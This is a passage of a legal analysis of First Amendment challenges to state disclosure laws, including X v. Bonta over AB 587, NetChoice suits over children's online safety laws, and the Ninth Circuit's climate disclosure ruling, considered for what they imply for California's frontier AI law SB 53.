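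The ruling that the reports were not commercial speech decided the case. California did not dispute that the provisions regulated speech by its content, so strict scrutiny applied, and the state did not argue that they could survive it. California had argued that the law would survive Central Hudson if Zauderer did not apply, but it had no fallback argument if the reports were not commercial speech.

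Smith found that the provisions were probably not narrowly tailored. He suggested that consumers would still learn something useful if a company disclosed whether it moderated certain categories without defining them, or published a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. He added in a footnote that he was not saying either alternative would be constitutional. Goldman objects that a rule that might also be unconstitutional is not really an alternative. That criticism is fair, but California had the burden of proof and had offered none.

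### What the opinion leaves open for existing policies

Smith wrote that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies "may be commercial speech", while its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them are "different in character and kind". A law that requires a company only to publish a policy it already has might therefore face a less demanding First Amendment test and survive it.

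But AB 587 also dealt with existing policies. Bonta and colleagues had pointed out that the provision on definitions required only information that readers could find in X's terms of service, which X already posted voluntarily. X had not appealed the part of Shubb's ruling that upheld the duty to post those terms. Smith answered that the lack of any duty to adopt a policy was "immaterial or at least non-dispositive".

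He seems to have been troubled that the state chose the topics and that companies had to recast their practices "in language prescribed by the State". He distinguished the Texas and Florida laws on similar grounds, because they required platforms to disclose standards or statistics but not to address particular controversial categories. On this reading, a state is safer ordering a company to publish its own document than making it answer the state's questions, especially about racism and misinformation. The distinction could help California defend SB 53, which lets developers write their safety frameworks in their own words.

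### The argument over editors and businesses

The groups that supported X mostly compared it to a newspaper. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) argued that people on social media are readers or viewers, not buyers, and that moderation policies "are not advertisements; they are statements of editorial policy".

FIRE also said California was using disclosure to "nudge" companies into removing speech the state could not ban. It cited language in a legislative committee report about pressuring companies to "eliminate hate speech and disinformation". The group compared the law to a Rhode Island commission that had advised booksellers which racy titles to avoid, a practice the Supreme Court held unconstitutional in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Smith did not rely on this argument, because he considered lawmakers' motives irrelevant to a facial challenge. He did take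 into account the public criticism companies would face after publishing their reports.

In *9th Circuit*, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warned that a win for California would endanger news organizations. The committee argued in its brief that forcing speakers to disclose their editorial standards "burdens fully protected expression twice over", by discouraging them from publishing material that the mandate makes costlier or riskier and by keeping them from describing their practices in their own way. Judge Anthony Johnstone raised a similar concern at oral argument, asking whether California could force the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s opinion page to explain how it planned to address ideological balance.

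The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the business lobby, also filed a brief urging the court to hold that AB 587 "violates the First Amendment". Its interest went beyond social media, since a narrow definition of commercial speech helps any business that wants to resist a disclosure law. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, welcomed the decision as "pro-business" in *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024).

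The state replied that these were factual disclosures about a commercial service. X calls its terms part of a "legally binding contract" with its users, so information about which posts X removes helps users understand that contract. People can dispute whether a particular post is hate speech, but not how many posts X labeled that way. The state added that X could describe its policies however it liked, and that X had not identified any statement in its January 2024 report that conflicted with its mission. It also argued that controversy is a common reason for requiring disclosures, as with radiation from cell phones.

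Seventeen states and the District of Columbia joined a brief supporting California. They included New York and Illinois, which later passed frontier AI disclosure laws.

The state's argument is strongest on the statistics. A count of removed posts looks much more like a fact about a service than a political opinion. Smith gave the counts little separate attention, grouping them with the definitions because both provisions used the same list of categories. His argument is stronger on the definitions, which require a company to give its answer to a political question in a public report, although the company had normally published that answer already.

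X's own reports show how narrow the disagreement could be. In *AB587 Revisited*, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and other hate, reviewed the first two rounds of reports. It found that X had answered every question and had revealed that it had no definitions of radicalism or extremism. California would call that a plain fact about X's rules, but under Smith's reasoning, even a decision not to define a category could reveal the company's position.

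Goldman supports the result but thinks the reasoning is vulnerable. If customers use a report to decide whether to join a platform, the report affects the company's revenue, and another court could find the economic motive that Smith did not. Goldman would have relied on how such laws distort publishers' editorial choices. That ground would have been narrower. It would have protected X and newspapers but done less for a company that does not publish other people's speech. Smith's definition of commercial speech could help almost any company whose required report looks like an opinion.

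### The ruling was preliminary, and the settlement was partial

The Ninth Circuit held that X was likely to prove three of AB 587's report provisions unconstitutional, and on that basis ordered a preliminary injunction against only those three. FIRE's *X Corp. v. Bonta* says that the court agreed with FIRE "at least as to the reporting requirement". The panel expressly declined to decide whether the other report provisions were constitutional. It told Shubb to determine whether the three provisions could be separated from the rest of the law and, if so, whether to also block any other provisions X had challenged.

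The parties settled in an agreement filed on February 24, 2025. California accepted a declaration that the three provisions violate the First Amendment both in general and as applied to X, and X dropped its challenge to the rest of the law. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates the final judgment to March 2025. The judgment is permanent, but the state agreed to it, so no court held a trial on the law or issued a final ruling on a contested challenge.

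| Duty under AB 587 | After the settlement |
|---|---|
| Post terms of service, including how to flag content and what the company may do about it | Still in force |
| Report the current terms and any changes | Still in force |
| Report whether the terms define the listed categories, and how | Unconstitutional |
| Report policies that address the listed categories | Unconstitutional |
| Report statistics on flagged content in the listed categories | Unconstitutional |
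| Describe automated moderation, responses to user reports, removal of posts and users, and gaps in language coverage | Still in force |

California also agreed to pay X $345,576 in legal costs, according to Goldman's *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*. That is about the maximum penalty for one violation lasting 23 days. The money may not have come from the attorney general's budget, because the Legislature listed the case in its analysis of SB 251, a 2025 bill to pay legal claims against the state.

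The day after the parties filed their agreement, the Supreme Court decided *Lackey v. Stinnie*, which limits attorney's fees for plaintiffs who win only a preliminary injunction. If the decision had come earlier, California might have avoided paying fees by repealing the three provisions instead of accepting a judgment against them.

### Enforcing what remains

After the settlement, a spokesperson for the attorney general told Courthouse News that the office was committed to enforcing "the remaining requirements of AB 587" (*X Corp., California reach agreement in free speech case*, 2025). Goldman doubts that the state is eager to do so. He thinks a company that the state sued would have a strong argument that even a surviving provision was unconstitutional as applied to it. He also expects companies to satisfy the law with vague generalities, which would leave the attorney general to argue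 in court about how much detail the state can demand.

The state may have had grounds to sue some companies before the Ninth Circuit ruled. ADL found that most companies had complied to some degree in early 2024, but that some might have broken the law. Meta gave percentages where the law called for numbers of views and shares. TikTok did not directly report how often users had viewed material before its removal. YouTube said that the law did not cover it and that it was filing voluntarily. ADL estimated that fines could have reached almost $3 million per company by mid-2024, but mentioned no action by the state.

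The state may have held back because it feared losing the law, particularly while X's appeal was pending, or because it was being patient with companies filing a complicated report for the first time. Either way, it can no longer bring those cases, because the gaps in Meta's and TikTok's reports were in the statistics, which California has since agreed it cannot constitutionally require.

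## The NetChoice suits against state technology laws

X sued alone over AB 587, but the plaintiff in most challenges to state internet laws is NetChoice, a Washington trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix. Bloomberg Law's *Child Online Safety Laws* (2026) reports that nearly 20 states have passed children's online privacy and safety laws since 2022, and that NetChoice is the main driver of the lawsuits against them. The frontier AI disclosure laws probably also cover two NetChoice members, Google and Meta.

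### How the suits work

NetChoice usually sues a state's attorney general in federal court before a law takes effect. It argues that the law, or large parts of it, violates the First Amendment on its face, and asks for a preliminary injunction that protects at least its own members. Because the association sues in its own name, no single company has to put its name on a case against a child safety law. Fear of bad publicity is therefore less likely to deter a challenge than it would be if each company had to sue for itself.

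Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has long opposed these suits. In *Far From a Punt* (2024), she objects that NetChoice asks judges to throw out entire laws before any state has enforced them or any company has tried to comply. A judge then has to predict what a law will do, with little evidence beyond its text and the two sides' predictions.

NetChoice filed at least three suits against state technology laws in November 2026. On November 13, it challenged a New York law that will require social media platforms to display mental health warnings. Foster (2026) writes for the association in *NetChoice Sues New York* that the state is forcing services to act as its "mouthpieces". A judge had already blocked a similar Colorado law, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. On November 24, NetChoice sued over New York's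 limits on addictive feeds and Vermont's design rules for children's services. In EPIC's *NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits Against Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code*, Iorio argues that the association's influence comes from threatening legislators with lawsuits. If so, NetChoice deters some legislators before an attorney general has a law to enforce.

### Early wins that did not last

In its review of the year, NetChoice (2025) counted 10 new cases and four permanent injunctions. Three blocked age-verification or parental-consent laws in Arkansas, Ohio and Louisiana. The fourth blocked a Maryland rule that stopped companies from telling customers that a tax on digital advertising had raised their prices. The review also listed several preliminary injunctions, and setbacks in California, Florida and Mississippi.

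This is a litigant's own tally, and appeals courts have since undone or narrowed some of the wins.

| Law | NetChoice's result in 2025 | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio's parental consent law for social media | Permanent injunction | The Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in June, then put its ruling on hold while NetChoice seeks Supreme Court review |
| Georgia's limits on social media for children under 16 | Preliminary injunction | The Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge in October |
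| California's design code for children's services | Preliminary injunction against the whole law | The Ninth Circuit vacated most of the injunction in March |

Techdirt, a technology blog that usually sides with NetChoice on these laws, blamed the Ohio ruling on a "moral panic" about social media. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) reported the Georgia decision. NetChoice previewed its petition to the Supreme Court in October, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

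NetChoice also won rulings in 2026. Its *Litigation Center* page reports that the Fifth Circuit kept the central requirement of a Texas children's law blocked, and that the Sixth Circuit threw out a ruling that had let Tennessee enforce its age-verification law. Trial judges blocked laws in Arkansas and Virginia.

An attorney general who loses an early round may still win the case, but the state can lose years of enforcement in the meantime. Most of these laws restrict who can use a service, which raises different questions from a duty to publish information. The cases about Florida's and Texas's disclosure rules and California's risk reports are much closer comparisons for the frontier AI laws.

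### What Florida and Texas could make platforms disclose

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large social media companies from removing posts and users for political reasons. Both laws also required disclosures, including explanations of individual removals to the users affected. Florida's law required platforms to publish their moderation standards, notify users of rule changes, and let users see how many people had viewed their posts. Texas's law required platforms to publish a policy on acceptable content and to report removal statistics twice a year.

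In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit applied *Zauderer* and allowed most of Florida's disclosure rules, but it blocked the duty to give a "thorough rationale" for each removal. YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in a single quarter, and a platform could owe up to $100,000 on each claim that an explanation was inadequate. The court thought this burden would discourage platforms from moderating posts at all.

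The Fifth Circuit upheld all of Texas's disclosure rules under *Zauderer* that September, including the duty to explain removals. The platforms had to show that the rules would discourage protected speech, and the court thought they had not. Showing that compliance would be expensive or technically difficult was not enough.

The two courts disagreed about whether a state could make platforms explain each decision, but agreed that it could make them publish general policies. A safety framework is closer to a general policy, since a developer does not have to justify a billion separate decisions.

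The Supreme Court vacated both judgments in *Moody v. NetChoice*, so neither is binding precedent. Because it had agreed to review only the limits on moderation and the duty to explain removals, it did not decide whether states may require platforms to disclose general policies and statistics. It told the lower courts to ask whether requiring explanations for removals would unduly burden expression, and cited *Zauderer*. That citation gives states some support for arguing that *Zauderer* covers more than misleading advertising, though the Court did not settle the point.

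The Court also said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. To use that argument against a safety report requirement, a developer would first have to show what expression of its own the report affects.

### Moody's rule for challenging a whole law

*Moody* helps states mainly by making facial challenges harder. Outside free speech cases, a facial challenger ordinarily must show that a law is invalid in every application, or at least that it has no plainly legitimate scope. In First Amendment cases, the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A court first works out which activities and companies the law regulates, then decides which of those applications violate the First Amendment and weighs them against the rest.

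Suppose a law covers 1,000 companies and violates the rights of 200 social networks but not of 800 shops, banks and ticket sellers. NetChoice would probably lose a facial challenge, although courts weigh a law's applications instead of just counting them. The 200 networks could still bring as-applied challenges, and the state could meanwhile enforce the law against everyone else.

The rule also requires the challenger to gather evidence about companies it does not represent. NetChoice knows how Facebook and YouTube work, but a broad internet law may also cover thousands of smaller services. The Ninth Circuit has acknowledged that describing them all might be unrealistic, but has said that a challenger accepts this burden by asking a court to strike down a whole law.

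Florida's case shows how much time a state can gain. Judge Robert Hinkle blocked the 2021 law soon after it passed. Techdirt reports that in June 2026, after the two sides had exchanged evidence, he refused to rule for either of them without a trial, and that he also called the law "literally impossible" to obey. Before *Moody*, a judge with that opinion of a law might well have ended the case.

This protection is much weaker for the frontier AI disclosure laws, because they cover perhaps a dozen companies and a challenger could describe every one to the court. Each large developer has the same basic duty to publish a framework, so if that duty violates one developer's rights, it may well violate the rights of all of them.

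### California's reports on risks to children

The Ninth Circuit has already ruled against a duty of this kind. California's legislature unanimously passed the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. The Act covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Before offering such a service, a company had to write a report on the risks its data handling posed to children. The report had to address eight subjects, where applicable, including whether the service's design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content", whether its algorithms could harm them, and whether its features kept users on the service longer.

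The company then had to write a plan with a timetable for reducing the risks before children used the service, and give its reports to the attorney general on request. Only the attorney general could enforce the law. Penalties were up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation on a service with a million young users could in theory cost $2.5 billion.

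NetChoice sued in December 2022. Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole law in September 2023. On appeal, California argued that the reports were incidental to rules about data and that companies did not have to express any message. The reports were also confidential, even after a company gave them to the state.

Judge Smith rejected these arguments in the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), which he wrote 19 days before his opinion in X's case. He held that writing a report requires a company to speak, even if only the government reads it. He also thought the law made companies act as censors for the state, because they had to find material that might harm children and plan how to keep children away from it.

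California suggested that a company could estimate how often children would encounter harmful material without giving an opinion on what was harmful. Smith answered with the state's own example of a student who researches eating disorders for school and then sees more posts about them. The company cannot say whether those posts are a risk until it decides which posts about eating disorders are harmful. The law therefore required companies to "opine on" a controversial subject, and their opinions were not commercial speech.

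The reporting requirement was therefore subject to strict scrutiny, which it probably failed. California could have encouraged companies to offer voluntary content filters, taught parents and children to use them, or relied on existing criminal laws. It could also have required disclosures about data practices and product design without asking about harmful content. Smith gave little weight to the reports' confidentiality, which might reduce the burden on companies but also meant that the reports would do less to inform the public.

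This part of the law failed even under *Moody* because it raised the same constitutional problem for every covered company. Each one had to assess whether its service might expose children to harmful material, even if the answer was no. NetChoice therefore did not need to examine how the law applied to each online service.

### Would a report on catastrophic risk fail too?

A frontier developer could quote much of that opinion against SB 53. A judgment about whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon is an opinion about a disputed future danger. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they reduce the risks, much as the children's code required companies to do.

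But Smith also limited his ruling. He wrote that requiring companies to report "certain types of risks potentially created by their services might not create a problem". He objected to the code because the risk in this case was children seeing "disfavored speech online". He contrasted the code with a California privacy rule that requires companies to disclose how many requests they receive from customers to see, correct or delete their data.

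This is probably the most useful passage in the opinion for a state defending a frontier law. SB 53 addresses mass death or vast property damage, not exposure to an upsetting post. A developer's best reply would be that a chatbot's weapon instructions are also speech, so the state is still asking the developer to decide which speech is dangerous. That argument is weaker for a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or for a model's escape from its developer's control.

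However, the passage is not a holding. Smith said only that other risk reports "might not" cause a problem, and a later panel could apply strict scrutiny to any law that compels opinions, whatever their subject.

### What survived in 2026

When the case went back to Freeman, NetChoice argued more broadly that whether the code covered a business depended on what the business published, so every part of the law had to pass strict scrutiny. Freeman agreed and blocked the whole law again.

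The same three Ninth Circuit judges vacated most of that order on March 12, 2026, in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). A service could fall under the code simply because many children used it. California named Lyft, StubHub, PayPal and Peloton as possible examples, and NetChoice had not addressed them. Smith, again writing for the court, noted that NetChoice had been in many such cases and was "presumably aware of the expectations for a facial challenge".

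The judges also lifted the injunction against a duty to estimate users' ages. Companies could avoid that duty by giving every user the privacy protections meant for children, and the judges could not tell from the evidence whether the duty restricted any speech.

California still could not require the risk reports, because the 2024 ruling on them was not part of the new appeal. The judges also upheld the injunction against several limits on using children's data and against the restrictions on "dark patterns", interfaces that manipulate users. Those rules relied on phrases such as "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being, which could cover anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings. The Constitution requires a law to give fair notice of what it forbids, and the judges thought companies could not tell what these phrases covered. A state can therefore lose part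 of a technology law because its wording is vague, even if the First Amendment argument against it fails.

The code had given companies that substantially complied with the report duties 90 days to fix a violation before the attorney general could sue. This grace period depended on the reports, so the courts had blocked it too. NetChoice argued that the legislature would not have passed the rest of the code without the grace period. The Ninth Circuit found the evidence inconclusive and sent the question back to Freeman.

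The code had no severability clause. Under California law, such a clause helps the state but is not conclusive, because judges also ask whether legislators would have wanted the remaining provisions on their own.

### SB 976, which California mostly won

NetChoice did worse against SB 976, a 2024 California law on social media and children. The law requires a parent's consent before a platform can show a minor an "addictive feed", roughly one that selects posts using information about the user. It also sets private defaults for minors' accounts and restricts the display of "like" counts.

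On September 9, 2025, the Ninth Circuit refused to block most of the California law. Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice LLC v. Bonta* explains that the evidence did not show how the feed rules would work across the internet, as a facial challenge requires. The court found the challenge to mandatory age checks premature because the regulations that would define them did not exist yet. It blocked only the rule on "like" counts, and later denied NetChoice's request for a rehearing by a larger panel.

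NetChoice also could not avoid *Moody* by arguing on behalf of particular members. Whether a feed expresses a company's views depends on how the company built it, and the court said the answer "will surely vary from platform to platform". Individual companies would have to present their own facts. A trade group could face the same obstacle if its challenge to SB 53 depended on the details of particular developers' frameworks, but probably not if it challenged the basic duty to publish a framework.

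Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, interprets this decision and the 2026 ruling on the children's code as large defeats for NetChoice. Johnson filed a brief for California in the second case, but the results largely support this interpretation.

SB 976's own disclosure rule, which required companies to publish yearly figures on how many minors used their services and how many had a parent's consent, did much worse. The trial judge blocked it in December 2024 because he saw no reason to think that publishing the numbers would reduce children's use of social media. NetChoice's appeal concerned only the parts of the law he had not blocked, so California's victory in September did not revive the disclosures.

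Here, restrictions on the product survived but a duty to publish plain statistics did not, even though people often think of disclosure as milder than regulating what companies do. A state defending SB 53 would need to explain what publication achieves rather than assume that a court will find the benefit obvious.

### How attorneys general responded

The suits delayed enforcement in California, partly with the state's cooperation. When NetChoice renewed its challenge to the children's code after the 2024 ruling, the state agreed to temporarily stay enforcement, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The firm wrote in March 2026 that the code might remain unenforceable for some time and that it was not yet clear whether NetChoice would seek another injunction.

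A state that agrees to a stay may still intend to defend its law. If a judge seems likely to block the law anyway, the state loses little by waiting and gains time to assemble evidence. Bonta kept defending the code and appealed both injunctions.

The trial judge in the SB 976 case refused to block most of the law, but then delayed all of it while NetChoice appealed. In *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025), the California Attorney General welcomed the Ninth Circuit's decision, which let most of the law take effect while the case continued. The ruling on age checks also gave the state some protection, since NetChoice could not challenge regulations that the attorney general had not finished writing.

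After NetChoice sued over Utah's 2023 social media law, the state postponed the law's effective date from March to October 2024, and the legislature replaced the law. A federal judge blocked the replacement in September 2024.

Other states pushed to enforce their laws while NetChoice's suits were pending. The Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce its age limits for social media during an appeal, and the Fifth Circuit did the same for Mississippi. The Supreme Court declined to block enforcement in Mississippi. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that decision but wrote that the law was "likely unconstitutional", according to NetChoice. In Nebraska, a judge let the state enforce part of a law that gives parents tools to monitor their children's messages, and NetChoice appealed in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Wants Court To Block Nebraska Minor-Monitoring Law* (2026).

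In April 2025, while NetChoice's challenge to Florida's new age-limit law was pending, the state's attorney general sued Snap, the owner of Snapchat and a NetChoice member, in state court. The complaint cited both the new law and Florida's older law against deceptive business practices, so the state would still have a case if a judge threw out the age limits.

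## The climate disclosure ruling of November 2026

In the cases about AB 587 and the children's design code, the Ninth Circuit objected to laws that made companies judge what people say online. Judge Smith left open whether a state could require reports on other kinds of risk. On November 9, 2026, a different Ninth Circuit panel addressed part of that question in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. It ruled that California can probably make companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions, but probably cannot make them publish assessments of how climate change threatens their finances.

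SB 53 also requires companies to assess future risks, so a developer challenging it now has a recent Ninth Circuit precedent to cite.

### What the two climate laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 253 and SB 261 in October 2023. SB 253 applies to companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the court's estimate that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 253, later wrote SB 53.

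SB 253 requires the companies it covers to report three categories of emissions each year. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, and Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions from its supply chain and customers. The first reports, due in November 2026, covered only Scopes 1 and 2, and Scope 3 reporting was to begin in 2027.

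SB 261 has a lower threshold of $500 million and covers about 2,675 companies. Each must publish a report every two years on its climate-related financial risk and what it has done to reduce or adapt to that risk. The risks include physical risks, such as floods, and "transition" risks, such as the cost of new climate rules.

A supermarket chain, for example, would report the exhaust from its own delivery trucks under Scope 1 and the emissions from powering its freezers under Scope 2. Scope 3 would include methane from cattle on ranches that supply its beef. Under SB 261, the chain would have to discuss whether drought could disrupt its suppliers, how a carbon tax might affect its profits, and how it planned to respond.

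### A year on hold, without an explanation

Several California business groups sued in 2024, before any company had to file a report. The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Farm Bureau Federation joined them. In August 2025, Judge Otis Wright in Los Angeles refused to block either law because he thought both regulated commercial speech.

The groups appealed and, because the first SB 261 reports were due on January 1, 2026, also asked for an injunction pending appeal, which blocks a law while a higher court considers the case. They took the request to the US Supreme Court on November 10, 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025). Eight days later the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 but not SB 253, and the Chamber's lawyer, Eugene Scalia (2025), withdrew the Supreme Court application the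 same day.

California lost the first round of risk reports to a Ninth Circuit order that came without an opinion. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) pointed out that nobody could tell whether the judges thought the Chamber would probably win or only that a pause was fairer in the meantime.

As in X's case, the state had not accused anyone of a violation, and a filing deadline was enough to make the companies sue. The penalty was also small. Gibson Dunn, which represented the business groups, puts the maximum under SB 261 at $50,000 a year, which is less than 0.01 percent of revenue for any company the law covers. The groups sued anyway, which suggests that SB 53's low fines would not, on their own, keep developers out of court.

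### Why a company's own emissions counted as commercial speech

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Kiyo Matsumoto, a trial judge visiting from Brooklyn. An emissions report advertises nothing, so Nguyen first had to decide whether it is commercial speech. At oral argument in January, California had argued that the relevant transaction was investment. JD Supra's *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument* recounts the state's point that investors, lenders and insurers use climate information when they decide where to put money and how to price risk.

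Nguyen accepted this kind of argument for Scopes 1 and 2. She wrote that emissions disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets" because higher emissions may mean a greater risk of poor returns. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that she also relied on the figures being factual and coming from a company's own operations. A company could report them without accepting blame for climate change or endorsing the state's policies.

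This is a broader view of commercial speech than Smith took in X's case, where he looked for the terms of an actual or potential deal. A company's emissions are not a term of the sale of its shares, though they may affect their value. States can now argue that a fact that interests investors is commercial even if no customer reads it.

The majority then applied the Central Hudson test, without deciding whether the more lenient Zauderer review was available. California therefore needed evidence, and the court credited studies that found companies' emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting. The state had no comparable evidence in the SB 976 case, in which a judge blocked a requirement to report yearly figures on young users.

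California claimed three interests, and the court accepted two as substantial. One was giving investors accurate data that companies have and investors lack. The other was reducing emissions, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had argued in its brief that the state had disclaimed that interest.

The court rejected California's asserted interest in preventing misleading speech. California argued that some companies deceived the public by advertising themselves as green. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court found no proof that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled anyone. It also said that lobbying against climate bills while using environmental branding is not inherently misleading. The emissions reporting requirement survived anyway, so a state can justify a disclosure law without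 proving deception, at least under Central Hudson.

The Chamber also said that California should have confined the law to publicly traded companies or produced its own emissions estimates. The majority rejected both suggestions.

### Scope 3: facts about somebody else

Scope 3 figures are also factual, or at least estimates of facts, but the requirement to disclose them failed because they mostly describe the conduct of other businesses and people. The court found them "insufficiently tethered to the reporting entity's own operations and capital transactions" to be commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny.

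The state's interest in informing investors was not enough under that test. The supermarket chain does not know how much methane its suppliers' cattle produce. It would have to ask the ranchers or use an industry average, and the court thought neither method would be accurate enough to justify the burden. The court also thought investors could learn too little about a company's own financial risk from emissions so far removed from it. California had submitted no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

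The court named voluntary reporting and state-produced estimates as less burdensome alternatives. It had just rejected state-produced estimates as a reason to block Scopes 1 and 2. The availability of such estimates therefore defeated a disclosure requirement under strict scrutiny but not under Central Hudson.

### Predictions and value judgments

All three judges agreed that SB 261 was probably unconstitutional. In their view, unlike an emissions report, it required companies to predict matters such as future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and to make normative judgments, such as how climate change should influence their business model and strategy.

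The supermarket chain can check last year's fuel bills but not what Congress will do about carbon in 2035, and two honest managers could disagree about whether to prepare for a tax that may never come. Nguyen described the required content as "subjective ideological assessments". Reuters reported that the court also called the judgments "value-laden" and the subject "politically fraught" (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*).

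The court also objected that companies had to give these opinions within a framework the state had chosen. Smith had raised the same objection to AB 587. Strict scrutiny applied again. California could instead have encouraged voluntary disclosures, publicized existing ones, or regulated emissions directly.

| | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Scope 3 emissions | Climate risk reports |
|---|---|---|---|
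| What a company reports | Emissions from its operations and purchased energy | Emissions by suppliers, customers and others | Its financial risks and its response to them |
| Commercial speech? | Yes | No | No |
| Test | Central Hudson | Strict scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
| Informing investors | Substantial interest, which the reports advance | Data too inaccurate and too remote from the company's risk | Voluntary disclosure would burden speech less |
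| Reducing emissions | Studies show a fall of about 7 to 8 percent | No relevant evidence | No proof of an effect, and the state could regulate emissions directly |
| Likely result | Constitutional | Unconstitutional | Unconstitutional |

The distinction between facts and predictions is less clear than it appears in the table. A company has to choose methods and assumptions before it can calculate an emissions total. Predictions are also common in business disclosures that courts let stand. For example, public companies routinely warn investors in securities filings about lawsuits they might lose and regulations that might hurt them.

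The court may not have ruled against SB 261 solely because the law required predictions. The ruling supports two readings. A later court could emphasize the uncertainty of the forecasts, which would threaten almost any law that requires companies to assess future risks. Or it could emphasize the political dispute over climate change and the demand for opinions on business strategy, in which case a law about a less partisan danger would be safer.

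### Victory, defeat or a split?

The Chamber called the decision an "important victory". Daryl Joseffer, who runs its litigation center, said the ruling had stopped the "most onerous" requirements and that the Chamber would seek permanent injunctions. The business side's lawyers had described the earlier order against SB 261 as protection from being drafted into "state-sponsored climate advocacy".

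Ceres, a nonprofit that promotes sustainable business, called it a split ruling and reaffirmed its support for both laws. Some critics were much harsher. *Corporations Win “Free Speech” Right To Hide Pollution* (2026), a news item circulated by the Society of Environmental Journalists, emphasized that the court had blocked disclosure of companies' "biggest sources of climate pollution". The complaint is fair for Scope 3 emissions, which for a supermarket, for example, can far exceed those from its own trucks and stores. But the headline goes too far, because companies must still report the pollution they cause directly.

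Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked both laws entirely. He had also joined Smith's opinion in X's case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. The panel therefore declined to block the emissions disclosures by two votes to one and blocked the risk reports unanimously.

### What remains undecided

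The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so the court decided only who was likely to win. Both sides can still present more evidence to Wright. California might find studies on whether Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions, but evidence would help it less with SB 261, because much of the court's objection was to the kind of statement that law required.

The most urgent question is whether SB 253 can survive without its Scope 3 duty. At oral argument, the judges repeatedly returned to Scope 3 and asked both sides about the burden of reporting, according to the law firm Akin Gump, but they left severability for Wright to decide. If he finds the duty is not severable, he will probably have to block the whole law, including the emissions reports that the Ninth Circuit has just found constitutional.

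Either side could also ask a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the appeal. WilmerHale put the usual deadline at around November 23. The Dispute Index's timeline, last updated that day, listed no petition, although one could have come later. The Supreme Court might also take the case. A second First Amendment challenge to SB 261 is pending before a federal judge in the Eastern District of California.

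### How the climate agency behaved while it waited

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which writes the rules for both laws, said little in public about the litigation. After the November 2025 order, a spokesperson said only that the agency was reviewing it, according to California Insider's *Appeals Court Pauses California Climate Disclosure Law*. Farella Braun + Martel's *Ninth Circuit Grants Motion To Enjoin Enforcement of SB 261 Pending Appeal* explains that the order stopped CARB from enforcing SB 261 only against members of the groups that had sued.

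CARB kept working on SB 253, which the court had not blocked, but gave companies more time. The first deadline was originally June 30, 2026, but at a workshop in 2025 the agency announced that it would move to August 10, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025). In late June 2026, CARB withdrew its regulation from the state office that reviews such rules. The revised version, published in July, set the deadline at November 10.

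It also made the first reports easy to prepare. WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026) describes September guidance that let companies submit an existing annual report, figures already given to another program, or a short template. A company that had no emissions data and was not collecting any by December 5, 2024 could send a letter saying so. CARB invited companies to explain their methods but did not require them to.

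This may reflect caution about the lawsuit, since a company can't easily complain about the burden of a report it has already written. But an agency introducing a complicated rule to nearly 2,000 companies also has ordinary reasons to start gently, and CARB said its July changes were meant to clarify the requirements. It also kept the November 10 deadline, the day after the court ruled. No company could have missed a deadline under SB 253 before then, so CARB's willingness to penalize a company while a court was still considering the law had not been tested.

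## xAI's suits against California and Colorado

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has sued two state attorneys general over AI laws. Its California suit attacks a duty to publish summaries of training data, and the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in November 2026. Its Colorado suit attacked a law on discrimination by AI systems, which the legislature replaced before it took effect.

The California case is closer to SB 53 than the suits by social networks and business groups are. xAI is probably one of the dozen or so developers that the frontier AI disclosure laws cover. It also owns X, as Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). X defeated part of AB 587 in the same appeals court where xAI is now challenging another California disclosure law.

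### What AB 2013 requires

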